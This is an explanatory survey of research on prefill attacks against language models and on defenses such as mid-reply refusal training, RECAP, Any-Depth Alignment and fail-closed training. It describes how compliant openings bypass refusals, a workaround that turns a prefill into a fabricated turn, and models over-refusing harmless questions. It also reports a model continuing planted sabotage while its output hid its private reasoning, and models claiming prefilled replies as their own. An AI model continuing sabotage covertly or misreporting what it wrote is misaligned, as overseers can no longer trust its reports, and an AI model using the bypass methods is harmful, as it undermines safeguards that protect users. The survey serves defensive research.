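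Asking the model about its motives afterward doesn't solve the problem. In the preference tests, Opus 4.5 rejected a planted answer but still made up a social motive for giving it. An apology for planted misconduct is also weak evidence of guilt, though it is better evidence that the model will tell a user about a problem.

An evaluator who can read a model's private reasoning can compare it with the visible justification. In the sabotage test that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview's output was unfaithful to its private reasoning in 65% of cases where it continued the sabotage, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The partner took this to imply covert behavior. This is more serious than the continuation rate alone, because the output would have misled a user who read nothing else.

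Even so, the private reasoning may not reveal a motive the model had before the test. The planted transcripts already contained reasoning or actions aimed at compromising research, so the model may have been continuing a secret plan that someone else wrote. If all three models saw similar transcripts, this can't by itself explain why Mythos Preview hid its reasoning so much more often. But each percentage covers only the cases where that model continued, and those cases may have differed between models.

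An evaluator can learn more about a model's motives by planting opposing plans at the start of its responses. If the model continues a plan to weaken a monitoring system as readily as one to strengthen it, a tendency to stay consistent with the opening is enough to explain both. If it continues the harmful plan but abandons the helpful one, that tendency can't explain the difference, and the evaluator has reason to suspect a preference. The model's justifications matter less here than whether it treats the two plans differently.

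### Designing a fairer test

A single set of planted misconduct confounds who wrote the text with what it contains. The evaluator can separate them by varying both.

| Who wrote the earlier turns | Acceptable conduct | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model | Shows how often the model disowns its own ordinary work | Comes closest to the situation of interest |
| Another source | Shows how the model reacts to foreign text alone | The usual continuation evaluation |

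Suppose a model disowns 88% of foreign misconduct. If it also disowns 80% of acceptable foreign conduct but only 5% of its own acceptable conduct, it is probably recognizing the source. If it disowns only 10% of acceptable foreign conduct, it is mostly reacting to the misconduct. Transcripts of acceptable foreign conduct serve the same purpose as the preference tests' same-direction prefixes, which supported what the model would have said anyway.

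On-policy controls, meaning transcripts that the tested model wrote itself, are easier to obtain for mild problems than for serious misconduct. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which Claude models had taken destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session just before the destructive action and had both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 whether the session came from a Mythos model or from Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the session's source. If Anthropic had used only one source, it could have badly misjudged the difference.

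Real sessions introduce their own selection bias. Evaluators choose them because a particular model misbehaved there, so a new model with equally serious faults in other situations will look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges this bias. Evaluators can reduce it by collecting sessions from every model being compared and adding situations chosen without regard to any model's failures.

Evaluators need to score detection and resistance separately for each transcript, so that they can see how often a model continues text that it doesn't disown. It would be better to use a copy of the conversation to ask who wrote the text, before the model continues, so that neither response affects the other. Evaluators also need to word the question in more than one way, because a model that accepts the text as its own under a vague question may disown it under a detailed one. Even then, the transcripts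 that a model accepts may contain milder misconduct than those it disowns, so the two groups aren't perfectly comparable.

Making the planted text resemble the model's own writing also helps, as it did with the Claude models in the preference tests. The evaluator still has to measure detection afterward, because a more natural style won't hide an out-of-character decision or a fault in the software.

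To find such faults, Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the raw requests sent to the model and controlling for hidden metadata and differences in tool-call formatting. The transcripts should also have similar rates of task success, or a model's tendency to claim good work as its own could be mistaken for recognition. It also helps to ask the model to explain its attribution, because the explanation may be unreliable but can still point to something the evaluator can check. Opus 4.5's explanations mentioned the hidden tags, which people reading the transcripts in Inspect couldn't see.

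## Why refusals fail after a compliant opening, and training that restores them

An attacker, like an evaluator, can write the opening of a model's reply. If that opening agrees to a harmful request, many models go on to fulfill it, including models that almost always refuse the same request when asked directly. The usual explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, so a compliant opening skips the point where the model would have refused.

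### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow alignment. Suppose $h$ is a harmful reply to request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. Its probability is

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make this product very small by shrinking either factor. In the extreme case, it reduces the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one. The model then never gives the harmful reply on its own, but supplying $h_1$ removes the only factor that training changed.

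Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has started to comply. In supervised training, the model imitates example replies, and people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it writes itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

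Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. They then forced base models, which have had no chat or safety training, to begin their replies with refusal phrases. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests without a forced opening, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% with one, depending on the phrase. A forced conclusion can therefore make a model without safety training look safe, because the model only has to continue the refusal consistently, which it can learn to do from ordinary text.

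To see where safety training had changed the models' predictions, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model at every position of a prewritten harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})\,\log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

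The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply can open only by complying or refusing, and that the base model complies with probability 0.9 and the chat model with probability 0.02. The divergence at the first token is then about 3.1 bits. If both models give the same probabilities ten tokens into the harmful answer, the divergence there is zero. For both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

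The attack success rate followed a similar pattern. When its response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content for 42.1% of requests. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%, so most of the effect came from the first five.

Qi and colleagues also tested this account by protecting the first few tokens during further training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples normally raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers strongly penalized changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, and only weakly penalized later changes, the rate rose to 4.6%. Most of the model's safety behavior therefore depended on those few positions, at least when the model generated its own opening.

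### What the opening does inside the model

The divergence curves show where training changed a model's predictions, but they don't explain why a model that can recognize a harmful request still answers it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) examined this question in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and repeated some of the tests on models with 7 and 14 billion.

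Kwon trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the activations at the request's last token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a compliant opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Yet the harmful requests the model complied with had an average harm score of 0.975 on the probe, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

The opening could not have changed those harm scores, because the model processes the request first. The scores were high, so a failure to recognize harm doesn't explain why the model complied. Its recognition of harm still had some influence on whether it refused. After a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and the harm scores partly predicted which ones (AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer).

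Kwon next tried to restore refusal by adding the probe's harm direction to the model's activations while keeping the compliant opening. The test covered the opening and the next 18 tokens. The table shows how often the model refused for each place Kwon added the direction.

| Where the harm direction was added | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
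| A single token at the onset | 9% |

The first half covered the opening and about seven tokens after it. Adding the harm direction only to the tokens the model wrote itself restored almost no refusals, so the intervention had to include the imposed text. The harm direction was only a partial remedy, since a random direction of equal strength restored refusal in about 14% of cases in a closely related test.

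Kwon got better results with a richer signal, computed by averaging the model's early activations when it was refusing and subtracting the average when it was complying. Adding this difference during new compliant runs restored refusal for 74% of requests that weren't used to compute it, while a random change of the same size restored none. Replacing the activations at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests brought refusals back to 100%, but so did a control that used the average for harmless requests, because the replacement itself disrupted the opening.

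Kwon's most useful experiment for understanding forced conclusions compares models with and without safety training. A language model uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens. Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the imposed opening and, as a control, blocked as much attention to other parts of the prompt. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking attention to the opening cut the share of replies with harmful content from 51% to 18%, while the control left it at 50%. In the base version, the share fell from 64% to 25%, and the control again made no difference. The result was similar in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

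A base model has no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, so its dependence on the opening must come from how language models generally continue text. Because the chat model showed the same dependence, the mechanism is probably much the same as when GPT-4 invents factors for a number it has just called composite. Safety training seems to affect mainly what the model does once the opening no longer influences it. When Kwon blocked attention to the opening, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

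The experiment only partly explains why refusals fail. Blocking attention restored an explicit refusal in only 24% of cases, and the return of refusals did not clearly replicate in the 7B chat model, although harmful content still fell. Much larger models, with heavier safety training, may also respond differently.

### Who can still begin a model's reply

The problem also affects large, recent models. In November 2026, FAR.AI, a research organization that tests AI safeguards, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening of its response (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal rates in somewhat older open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, dropped from nearly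 100% to below 10% after a 25-token opening.

Closed models have been vulnerable too. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer harmful openings than most models did, but it refused less than 25% of requests once the opening reached 100 tokens. At the time, anyone with access to Anthropic's API could write the start of Claude's answer. Anthropic had promoted this as a way to skip preambles and keep Claude in character during role-play, and advised that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve its performance.

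Anthropic withdrew prefilling with the Claude 4.6 models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog for a software toolkit, records that these and later models reject prefills sent through any of those services. Agno's workaround is to add a user message after the unfinished assistant message, which turns the prefill into a fabricated earlier turn. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model also doesn't support forced tool use, a setting that makes a model call a tool even when it otherwise wouldn't.

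Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the change blocks the direct form of the attack for people who use Claude through these services, because Anthropic's servers assemble the text that Claude reads. Kimi's technical blog describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. Whoever runs the model assembles the text and can start the assistant's turn with anything, and the developer has no server in between to reject the request. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that developers cannot patch copies they have already released. They can publish a safer version, but the old one remains in circulation.

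Blocking prefills also doesn't fully protect closed models. Many attacks in the user's message try to make the model write a compliant opening itself, and Qi and colleagues point out that repeated random sampling can occasionally produce one too. The model then faces the same problem as after a prefill, so developers of both open and closed models have a reason to train their models to recover from such openings.

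### Teaching a model to refuse mid-reply

Qi and colleagues tried the most direct remedy. They built training examples in which a harmful reply breaks off, often in the middle of a sentence, and a refusal follows. The training minimized

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

In the first term, $r$ is a refusal and $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gave an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random length from 1 to 100. The second term preserves the model's original replies $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, and the researchers needed only 256 harmful examples.

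The loss covers the refusal but not the harmful text before it, so the model learns to recover from such text without learning to write it. The table gives the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

| Tokens of harmful reply imposed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The trained model's divergence from the base model also increased at later positions, as the shallow-alignment account predicts. Its general usefulness fell only slightly. In a standard comparison, graders preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

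All of the imposed openings in the table were shorter than the longest ones used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested 500-token openings on a Gemma-2-9B model that had received the same kind of training. It refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the untrained model refused at most 1.3%. Some of the protection therefore carried over to much longer openings, but it weakened. They conclude that the training only moves the point of failure later in the response.

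Their test may understate recovery a little, because they looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens. A model that refused later, or stopped helping without using a recognized phrase, would count as a failure.

Mid-reply refusal training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared several defenses on five models, using 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Mid-reply refusal training reduced the share of these questions answered from 98% to 26% for Llama3-8B and from 98% to 40% for Gemma2-2B. Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B answered no fewer than before, but they also gained the least protection against attacks through the prompt. A model that refuses too readily will do well on any test that contains only harmful requests, so Qi and colleagues' low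 attack success rates need to be read alongside results like these.

Other methods may also extend safety training beyond a reply's first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe replies. Models trained with the staged method also resisted imposed openings better. Since the method strengthened suppression at the first tokens too, the comparison doesn't show how much of that resistance came from suppression at later positions.

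### RECAP: rewarding a good ending after a bad start

Mid-reply refusal training gives the model one prescribed response, which is to stop and refuse. Reasoning models have more room to recover, because they can reconsider before they reply. They can also go wrong earlier, if someone plants text in their reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, studied this problem and developed a training method called RECAP. (This is a different group from the Peng and colleagues who measured anchoring.)

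They first tested how much planted reasoning could make a model's replies safer or less safe. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and had the other four continue it, then repeated the test with reasoning from the safest model. GPT-4o judged the final replies to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage judged safe.

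| Model | No planted reasoning | From the least safe model | From the safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSQwen-1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| DSQwen-7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| DSLlama-8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| DSQwen-14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| DSQwen-32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |

The paper's summary figures for these results, a 36.4% drop and a 91.7% rise, are averages of each model's relative change. In percentage points, the average drop was about 21 and the average rise about 20. The smallest model accounts for most of the 91.7% because its score more than tripled from a very low start, while DSQwen-14B gained less than 2 points.

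A sixth model, Qwen3-4B, scored 95.21 on its own. Reasoning from DSQwen-32B, the safest of the other five, improved weaker models but lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 84.35. The models followed the planted text whether it made them safer or less safe, much as the base models did when Qi and colleagues had them continue a refusal.

RECAP uses reinforcement learning to train a model to abandon flawed reasoning planted at the start of its own. For a harmful request, the training program begins the model's reasoning with unsafe reasoning from another model. For a harmless request, it plants reasoning that leans toward an unnecessary refusal. The model continues the reasoning and writes a final reply, and the reward depends only on the request and that reply. A model that follows the planted reasoning will help with the harmful request and refuse the harmless one, so it will score badly on both.

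For each request, the model makes $G$ attempts. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage $\hat A_i$ measures how much better it did than the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

In simplified form, training then increases

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\;\sum_{t=t_0}^{|o_i|} \rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i\right]$$

Here $o_i$ is the whole output, including any planted text, and $N$ is the number of tokens counted. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. The full version also limits how much a single update can gain by changing this ratio. If one of four attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about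 −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the others less likely.

The starting point $t_0$ is 1 when nothing is planted and $\ell + 1$ when the planted text has $\ell$ tokens, so training updates the model only for tokens it wrote itself. Without this restriction, a successful recovery would also reward the planted unsafe reasoning before it, and the model might learn to write such reasoning on its own.

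The model also needs to succeed on some attempts to learn. If all attempts at a request earn no reward, or all do well, the training program discards the request because comparing them provides no useful signal. RECAP therefore makes the model recover more often from openings it already sometimes recovers from, but it would not help with an opening from which the model never recovers.

### How well RECAP works

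Peng and colleagues trained DSLlama-8B and DSQwen-14B on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems with no planted reasoning. They compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The table gives safety scores for the first three tests and a helpfulness score for harmless questions that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better.

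| Model and training | Direct requests | Unsafe reasoning planted | Disguised requests | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSLlama-8B, original | 57.83 | 45.05 | 24.40 | 90.40 |
| DSLlama-8B, ordinary | 96.81 | 79.23 | 72.90 | 78.00 |
| DSLlama-8B, RECAP | 99.68 | 98.70 | 88.75 | 91.87 |
| DSQwen-14B, original | 68.69 | 49.20 | 34.40 | 96.00 |
| DSQwen-14B, ordinary | 99.04 | 80.51 | 77.60 | 96.80 |
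| DSQwen-14B, RECAP | 99.04 | 98.08 | 91.65 | 96.80 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised DSLlama-8B's score after planted unsafe reasoning by 34 points, and RECAP added 19 more. That further gain removed most of the remaining failures, cutting unsafe replies from about 65 out of 313 to about 4. RECAP's specific benefit is clearest in DSQwen-14B, which scored the same under both kinds of training on direct requests and harmless questions. RECAP helped only when someone had planted reasoning or disguised the request.

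RECAP made the model safer without making it refuse more often. Ordinary training made DSLlama-8B less helpful on harmless questions, but RECAP did not, presumably because it also rewarded the model for overriding needless caution. The model did as well or slightly better in mathematics after RECAP than after ordinary training.

The planted reasoning in these tests came from DSQwen-1.5B, and the training text came from DSQwen-7B. These models are closely related, so this alone is a modest test of generalization. Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with text from a small Llama model instead, and it scored 99.68 after planted reasoning, the same as with text from DSQwen-7B. The skill therefore doesn't seem to depend on the style of one source.

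Harder tests reduced the scores only slightly. In one, the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, so the model had to reply without any reasoning of its own. DSLlama-8B still scored 98.08 after RECAP, compared with 70.29 after ordinary training. This is somewhat surprising, since Peng and colleagues attribute RECAP's success largely to more frequent self-reflection. The model could not reconsider in its chain of thought, so it must be able to reject unsafe reasoning when it starts its reply. In another test, the researchers returned the model to the flawed reasoning after it had recovered, for a total of three rounds, and its score fell only from 98.72 to 97.44.

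RECAP was less effective against some attacks that used only the prompt. When attackers disguised requests as programming tasks, DSLlama-8B scored between 79 and 85 on safety after RECAP training, compared with 52 to 63 after ordinary training. Roughly one attack in five or six still succeeded against the RECAP-trained model.

### How much flawed reasoning to plant

Peng and colleagues varied the share, length and source of the planted text, using DSLlama-8B and planting text only for harmful requests.

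Adding planted reasoning to anywhere from 25% to 100% of the harmful requests gave better safety than adding none, but the benefit rose and then fell as the share grew. When every harmful request came with planted reasoning, the model never practiced starting safely by itself. Larger shares also made it refuse more harmless requests. The researchers chose half, matching the share of ordinary refusals that Qi and colleagues had used.

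Longer planted text generally helped up to 500 words. At 700 words, both safety and helpfulness fell, and the researchers suspect the model had come to rely too heavily on the planted reasoning.

When researchers planted reasoning that was already safe during training, the model ended up less safe than if they had planted nothing. It could earn the reward by following the planted text, so it had no need to correct anything and got less practice at reasoning safely by itself. Training on text from another source teaches a model to examine that text only if the text points toward an answer that loses the reward.

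In RECAP, planted text always points the wrong way, so a model could earn rewards by doing the opposite of whatever it finds at the start of its reasoning. The requests without planted text discourage this, because a model that reversed its own sound reasoning would lose rewards there. But a model that could tell planted reasoning from its own might learn to reverse only the planted kind, and the main experiments don't rule this out. Researchers could test for it by giving a trained model sound planted reasoning and checking whether it still reaches the right reply.

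RECAP also rewards a model only for resisting the unsafe reasoning. The model can earn the full reward by correcting that reasoning as if it were its own mistake, without reporting that someone else wrote it. In earlier tests, models often said they had intended replies that were in fact prefilled, and nothing in RECAP's reward would change that.

### Checking again during generation

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, adds a check while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights. Every 100 tokens or so, the software copies the conversation, inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant turn, and has the model continue the copy for up to 20 tokens. If the continuation is a refusal, the software stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

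Safety training is shallow, in that the model has learned to refuse at the start of a turn. The method works because the inserted marker makes the model behave as if it were starting a new one. By then, its context also contains the harmful text it has written, which gives it more evidence than it had at the beginning. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of requests even after 500 tokens of a harmful reply.

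A second version skips the trial continuation and applies a probe to the activations at the inserted marker. It stopped nearly 100% of harmful replies in every open model tested, with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. The two versions differed most clearly in a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse even at the marker. The probe still detected harm in that model's activations, so the model, like Kwon's, represented the harm without acting on it.

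Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to separate right after the user's request and became easier to separate as the reply grew. Kwon's probe, however, separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the request, probably because Kwon used plainly worded harmful requests, while Zhang and colleagues included requests written to hide their purpose. Kwon's probe also did much worse when the wording changed, giving unsafe requests from another dataset an average harm score of only 0.49. An imposed opening can't affect a monitor that reads only the request, but such a monitor can miss a disguised request whose harm would be clear from the reply.

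These results aren't directly comparable with those for training. A probe that flags a reply doesn't show that the model would have recovered by itself, and the probe protects users only while it is running. A company that runs its own model can use a probe alongside training, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

### Giving refusal more than one path

Coalson and Hong start from a different weakness. They found that six kinds of prompt-based attack all weaken a model's refusal direction. They call a safeguard that depends on one direction fail-open, because the model complies when that direction fails, whereas a fail-closed model would still refuse.

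Their training works in rounds. In each round, they find a refusal direction. They then remove it, along with all those found earlier, and train the model to refuse without them. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the first $k$ directions, each activation $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - Q_k Q_k^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

This training extends the removal of a single refusal direction, but removes it only temporarily, forcing the model to develop another way to refuse. After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama3-8B raised its attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. Prompt-based attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across the five trained models.

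Protection against imposed openings was much less consistent. Coalson and Hong tested openings of 5 to 25 tokens, and the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama3-8B remained between 83.5% and 87.5% and accounts for almost four-fifths of the 21.7% average.

Llama3-8B had also been the most robust of the five against attacks through the prompt, at 0.5%. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing about a model's protection against one kind of attack from its good protection against the other. A likely reason is that fail-closed training always starts the refusal at the first token. The model learns several ways to decide to refuse, but never practices refusing after it has begun to comply. Coalson and Hong likewise conclude that some models may still need training on imposed openings. They did not test reasoning models,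 so their results can't be compared directly with RECAP's.

### Would the same training help with harmless falsehoods?

A model that abandons unsafe reasoning might still defend the claim that 9677 is not prime. Peng and colleagues found the same weakness in mathematics, where planting flawed reasoning led models to more wrong solutions. But they planted no reasoning for the mathematics problems in training, and their main mathematics scores also come from problems without planted reasoning. Those scores show that RECAP did not damage the models' mathematics, but they don't measure whether the models became better at rejecting a false start.

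Kwon's comparison with base models gives some reason to expect the skill to carry over. If a model sticks to an imposed opening because of the general process of continuing text, training that weakens this tendency could help with any conclusion. RECAP's over-cautious openings are also closer to a harmless falsehood than its unsafe ones are. A model that starts by treating an innocent question as dangerous has made an ordinary error of judgment, and RECAP rewards it for correcting itself. However, Peng and colleagues measured helpfulness on harmless questions without planted reasoning, so even this form of recovery lacks a direct test.

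There are also reasons to expect the skill to stay narrow. Kwon's chat models fell back on refusal when the opening stopped influencing them, because safety training had taught them to refuse. Refusing doesn't help someone who asked whether 9677 is prime. The model needs the right answer, which it may have to work out. It can often judge from the request alone that a request is harmful, so it can learn to return to that judgment whatever its turn already contains. It has no equally general way to recognize that an arithmetic claim or a date is wrong.

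The reward is also harder to design. Peng and colleagues leave mathematics to future work partly because many lines of reasoning can lead to right or wrong answers, and researchers don't yet know which flawed ones would be most useful for training. A question of taste, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters, has no correct answer to reward. A developer could reward the model for returning to its usual preference, but that might also teach it to ignore good arguments.

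The fresh start in Any-Depth Alignment could be easier to adapt to false verdicts than its harm probe. Models often correct errors in a user's message that they would leave uncorrected in their own turn, so a copy of the model that begins a new turn might detect a false verdict. The software would need to compare the copy's answer with the original instead of just looking for a refusal.

Researchers could use existing models to test whether the recovery skill learned through RECAP carries over beyond safety. They would choose factual and mathematical questions that a model answers correctly both after RECAP and after ordinary reinforcement learning, then begin each version's response with the same wrong verdict. If the RECAP version returned to the right answer more often, the skill would have carried over. The test would also need responses that begin with correct verdicts, to catch a model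 that had merely learned to contradict its opening.

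## Training models to say that a conclusion was imposed

Training such as RECAP can teach a model to abandon an imposed opening, but the model may still treat that opening as its own mistake. Telling the reader that someone else wrote the opening is a different skill, and researchers have only begun to train it.

### What a useful flag would say

When a model's response already contains a conclusion, the model could usefully disclose that it didn't write the opening, that it is arguing a side someone asked it to argue, or that it would have answered differently. Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a model prefers indie games. If someone prefills its response with praise of indie games, the model agrees with an opening it didn't write. If a user asks for the best case for blockbusters, the model writes the whole response but disagrees with the conclusion.

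A note that a conclusion was imposed helps when the reader would otherwise be wrong about whose conclusion it is. A user who requested a persuasive essay already knows, so a note in the middle of the essay would be unnecessary. A note is also unnecessary when the imposed opening is just a brace that makes the model output structured data, because a brace doesn't state a conclusion. But the person who supplies an opening isn't always the person who reads the answer. A shop could begin its chatbot's advice with a recommendation of the shop's own brand, and customers would take this for the model's judgment. They would benefit most from learning what the model would have recommended without that opening.

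Even a good detector can produce mostly false flags if imposed openings are rare. Let $p$ be the share of conversations with an imposed opening, $d$ the share of these that the model flags, and $f$ the share of ordinary conversations that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a model flags 60% of conversations that have an imposed opening ($d$) and 1% of those that don't ($f$). In a test where half the conversations have an imposed opening, about 98% of the flags are correct. That falls to about 6% if only one conversation in a thousand has an imposed opening.

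### Training models to disown prefilled replies

Nguyen and colleagues trained nine open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer their question about whether an earlier reply was intended. The right answer was yes after an ordinary reply and no after a harmful prefill. They compared three methods, each training a small set of added weights. In supervised finetuning, the model imitated correct answers selected from its own attempts. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned from pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote four answers per conversation, and a classifier rewarded the correct ones. The researchers trained on three sets of harmful requests and tested on 584 requests from a fourth.

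In every model from 8B to 32B, all three methods widened the recognition gap, the difference between how often a model claims its ordinary and its prefilled replies. The gap grew only from 2.9 to about 6 points in Qwen3-32B, and results for the 3B and 4B models were mixed. The table gives percentages before and after DPO for five models. The last two columns show how often the models complied with harmful requests after a prefill, as judged by a smaller and a larger safety classifier.

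| Model | Ordinary replies claimed | Prefilled replies claimed | Attack success, smaller judge | Attack success, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9 → 71.1 | 19.2 → 4.1 | 59.4 → 53.1 | 62.5 → 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.1 → 93.0 | 30.3 → 36.0 | 47.6 → 61.0 | 61.3 → 67.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.7 → 92.8 | 20.7 → 26.2 | 55.8 → 58.9 | 63.0 → 66.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8 → 59.9 | 33.0 → 13.7 | 57.9 → 65.8 | 65.2 → 69.0 |
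| Gemma-3-27B | 44.5 → 51.0 | 42.0 → 23.5 | 39.6 → 66.4 | 46.1 → 69.0 |

For most models, the gap widened mainly because they claimed more of their ordinary replies. After DPO, Qwen3-8B even claimed slightly more of its prefilled replies than before. Fewer false denials are an improvement, but they don't help a reader who needs a warning about planted text. For the two Gemma models in the table, most of the gain under DPO came instead from disowning prefilled replies.

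The training also didn't require the models to recognize who wrote the text, since a model could again do well just by saying it wrote the refusals and didn't write the compliant replies. To rule this out, the training would need to include harmful replies that the model wrote itself and harmless ones that someone else began.

Results on a second question strengthen this doubt. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, a question not used in training, the models did no better than before and sometimes worse. Llama-3.1-8B's gap on this question fell from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3, depending on the method, and Gemma-3-12B's fell from 21.2 to between 13.2 and 16.4. Gemma-3-27B had reported tampering more often after ordinary replies than after prefilled ones, and training made this worse. If the models had learned where their words came from, they should have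 improved on both questions. Two of the methods trained the models on their own explanations, which tended to cite policy or a lack of intent instead of another author, so these methods may have reinforced a false account.

### Why the models became easier to attack

After models were trained to disown harmful replies, prefill attacks succeeded more often on most of them, as scored by the smaller judge. The largest increase was in Gemma-3-27B after reinforcement learning, from 39.6% to 68.2%, or 28.6 points. With the larger judge, that increase was 23.5 points. The choice of judge mattered much more for Gemma-3-4B, where the increase under the same method was 26.4 points with the smaller judge and 4.8 with the larger. Attack success still rose under the larger judge for every combination of model and method except one, though some increases were too small to mean much.

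This is surprising because the training scored only the answer to the follow-up question and never rewarded harmful text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that shared weights are the likely cause. A model uses the same weights to continue a prefill and to read the prefilled reply when it answers the follow-up question, so training it to answer that question can also change how it continues prefills.

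They did not test this explanation. The model does use the same weights throughout a conversation, as the explanation assumes, and this shows how a side effect could occur. But it doesn't explain why the change favored compliance, or why it was so large in Gemma-3-27B and close to zero in Qwen3-32B.

Another possibility is that almost any finetuning can weaken refusals. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained models to report when someone had altered their activations. After this training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, even when no one was altering its activations. This explanation fits only some of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained. According to the smaller judge, the Gemma models' compliance with direct requests rose by 3 to 6 percentage points after training, but the Qwen models' compliance barely changed and Llama-3.1-8B's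 fell.

A control experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers would train the models on the same prefilled conversations but with an unrelated follow-up question, such as what language the reply was in. If attack success rose just as much, learning to disown the reply would not be the cause.

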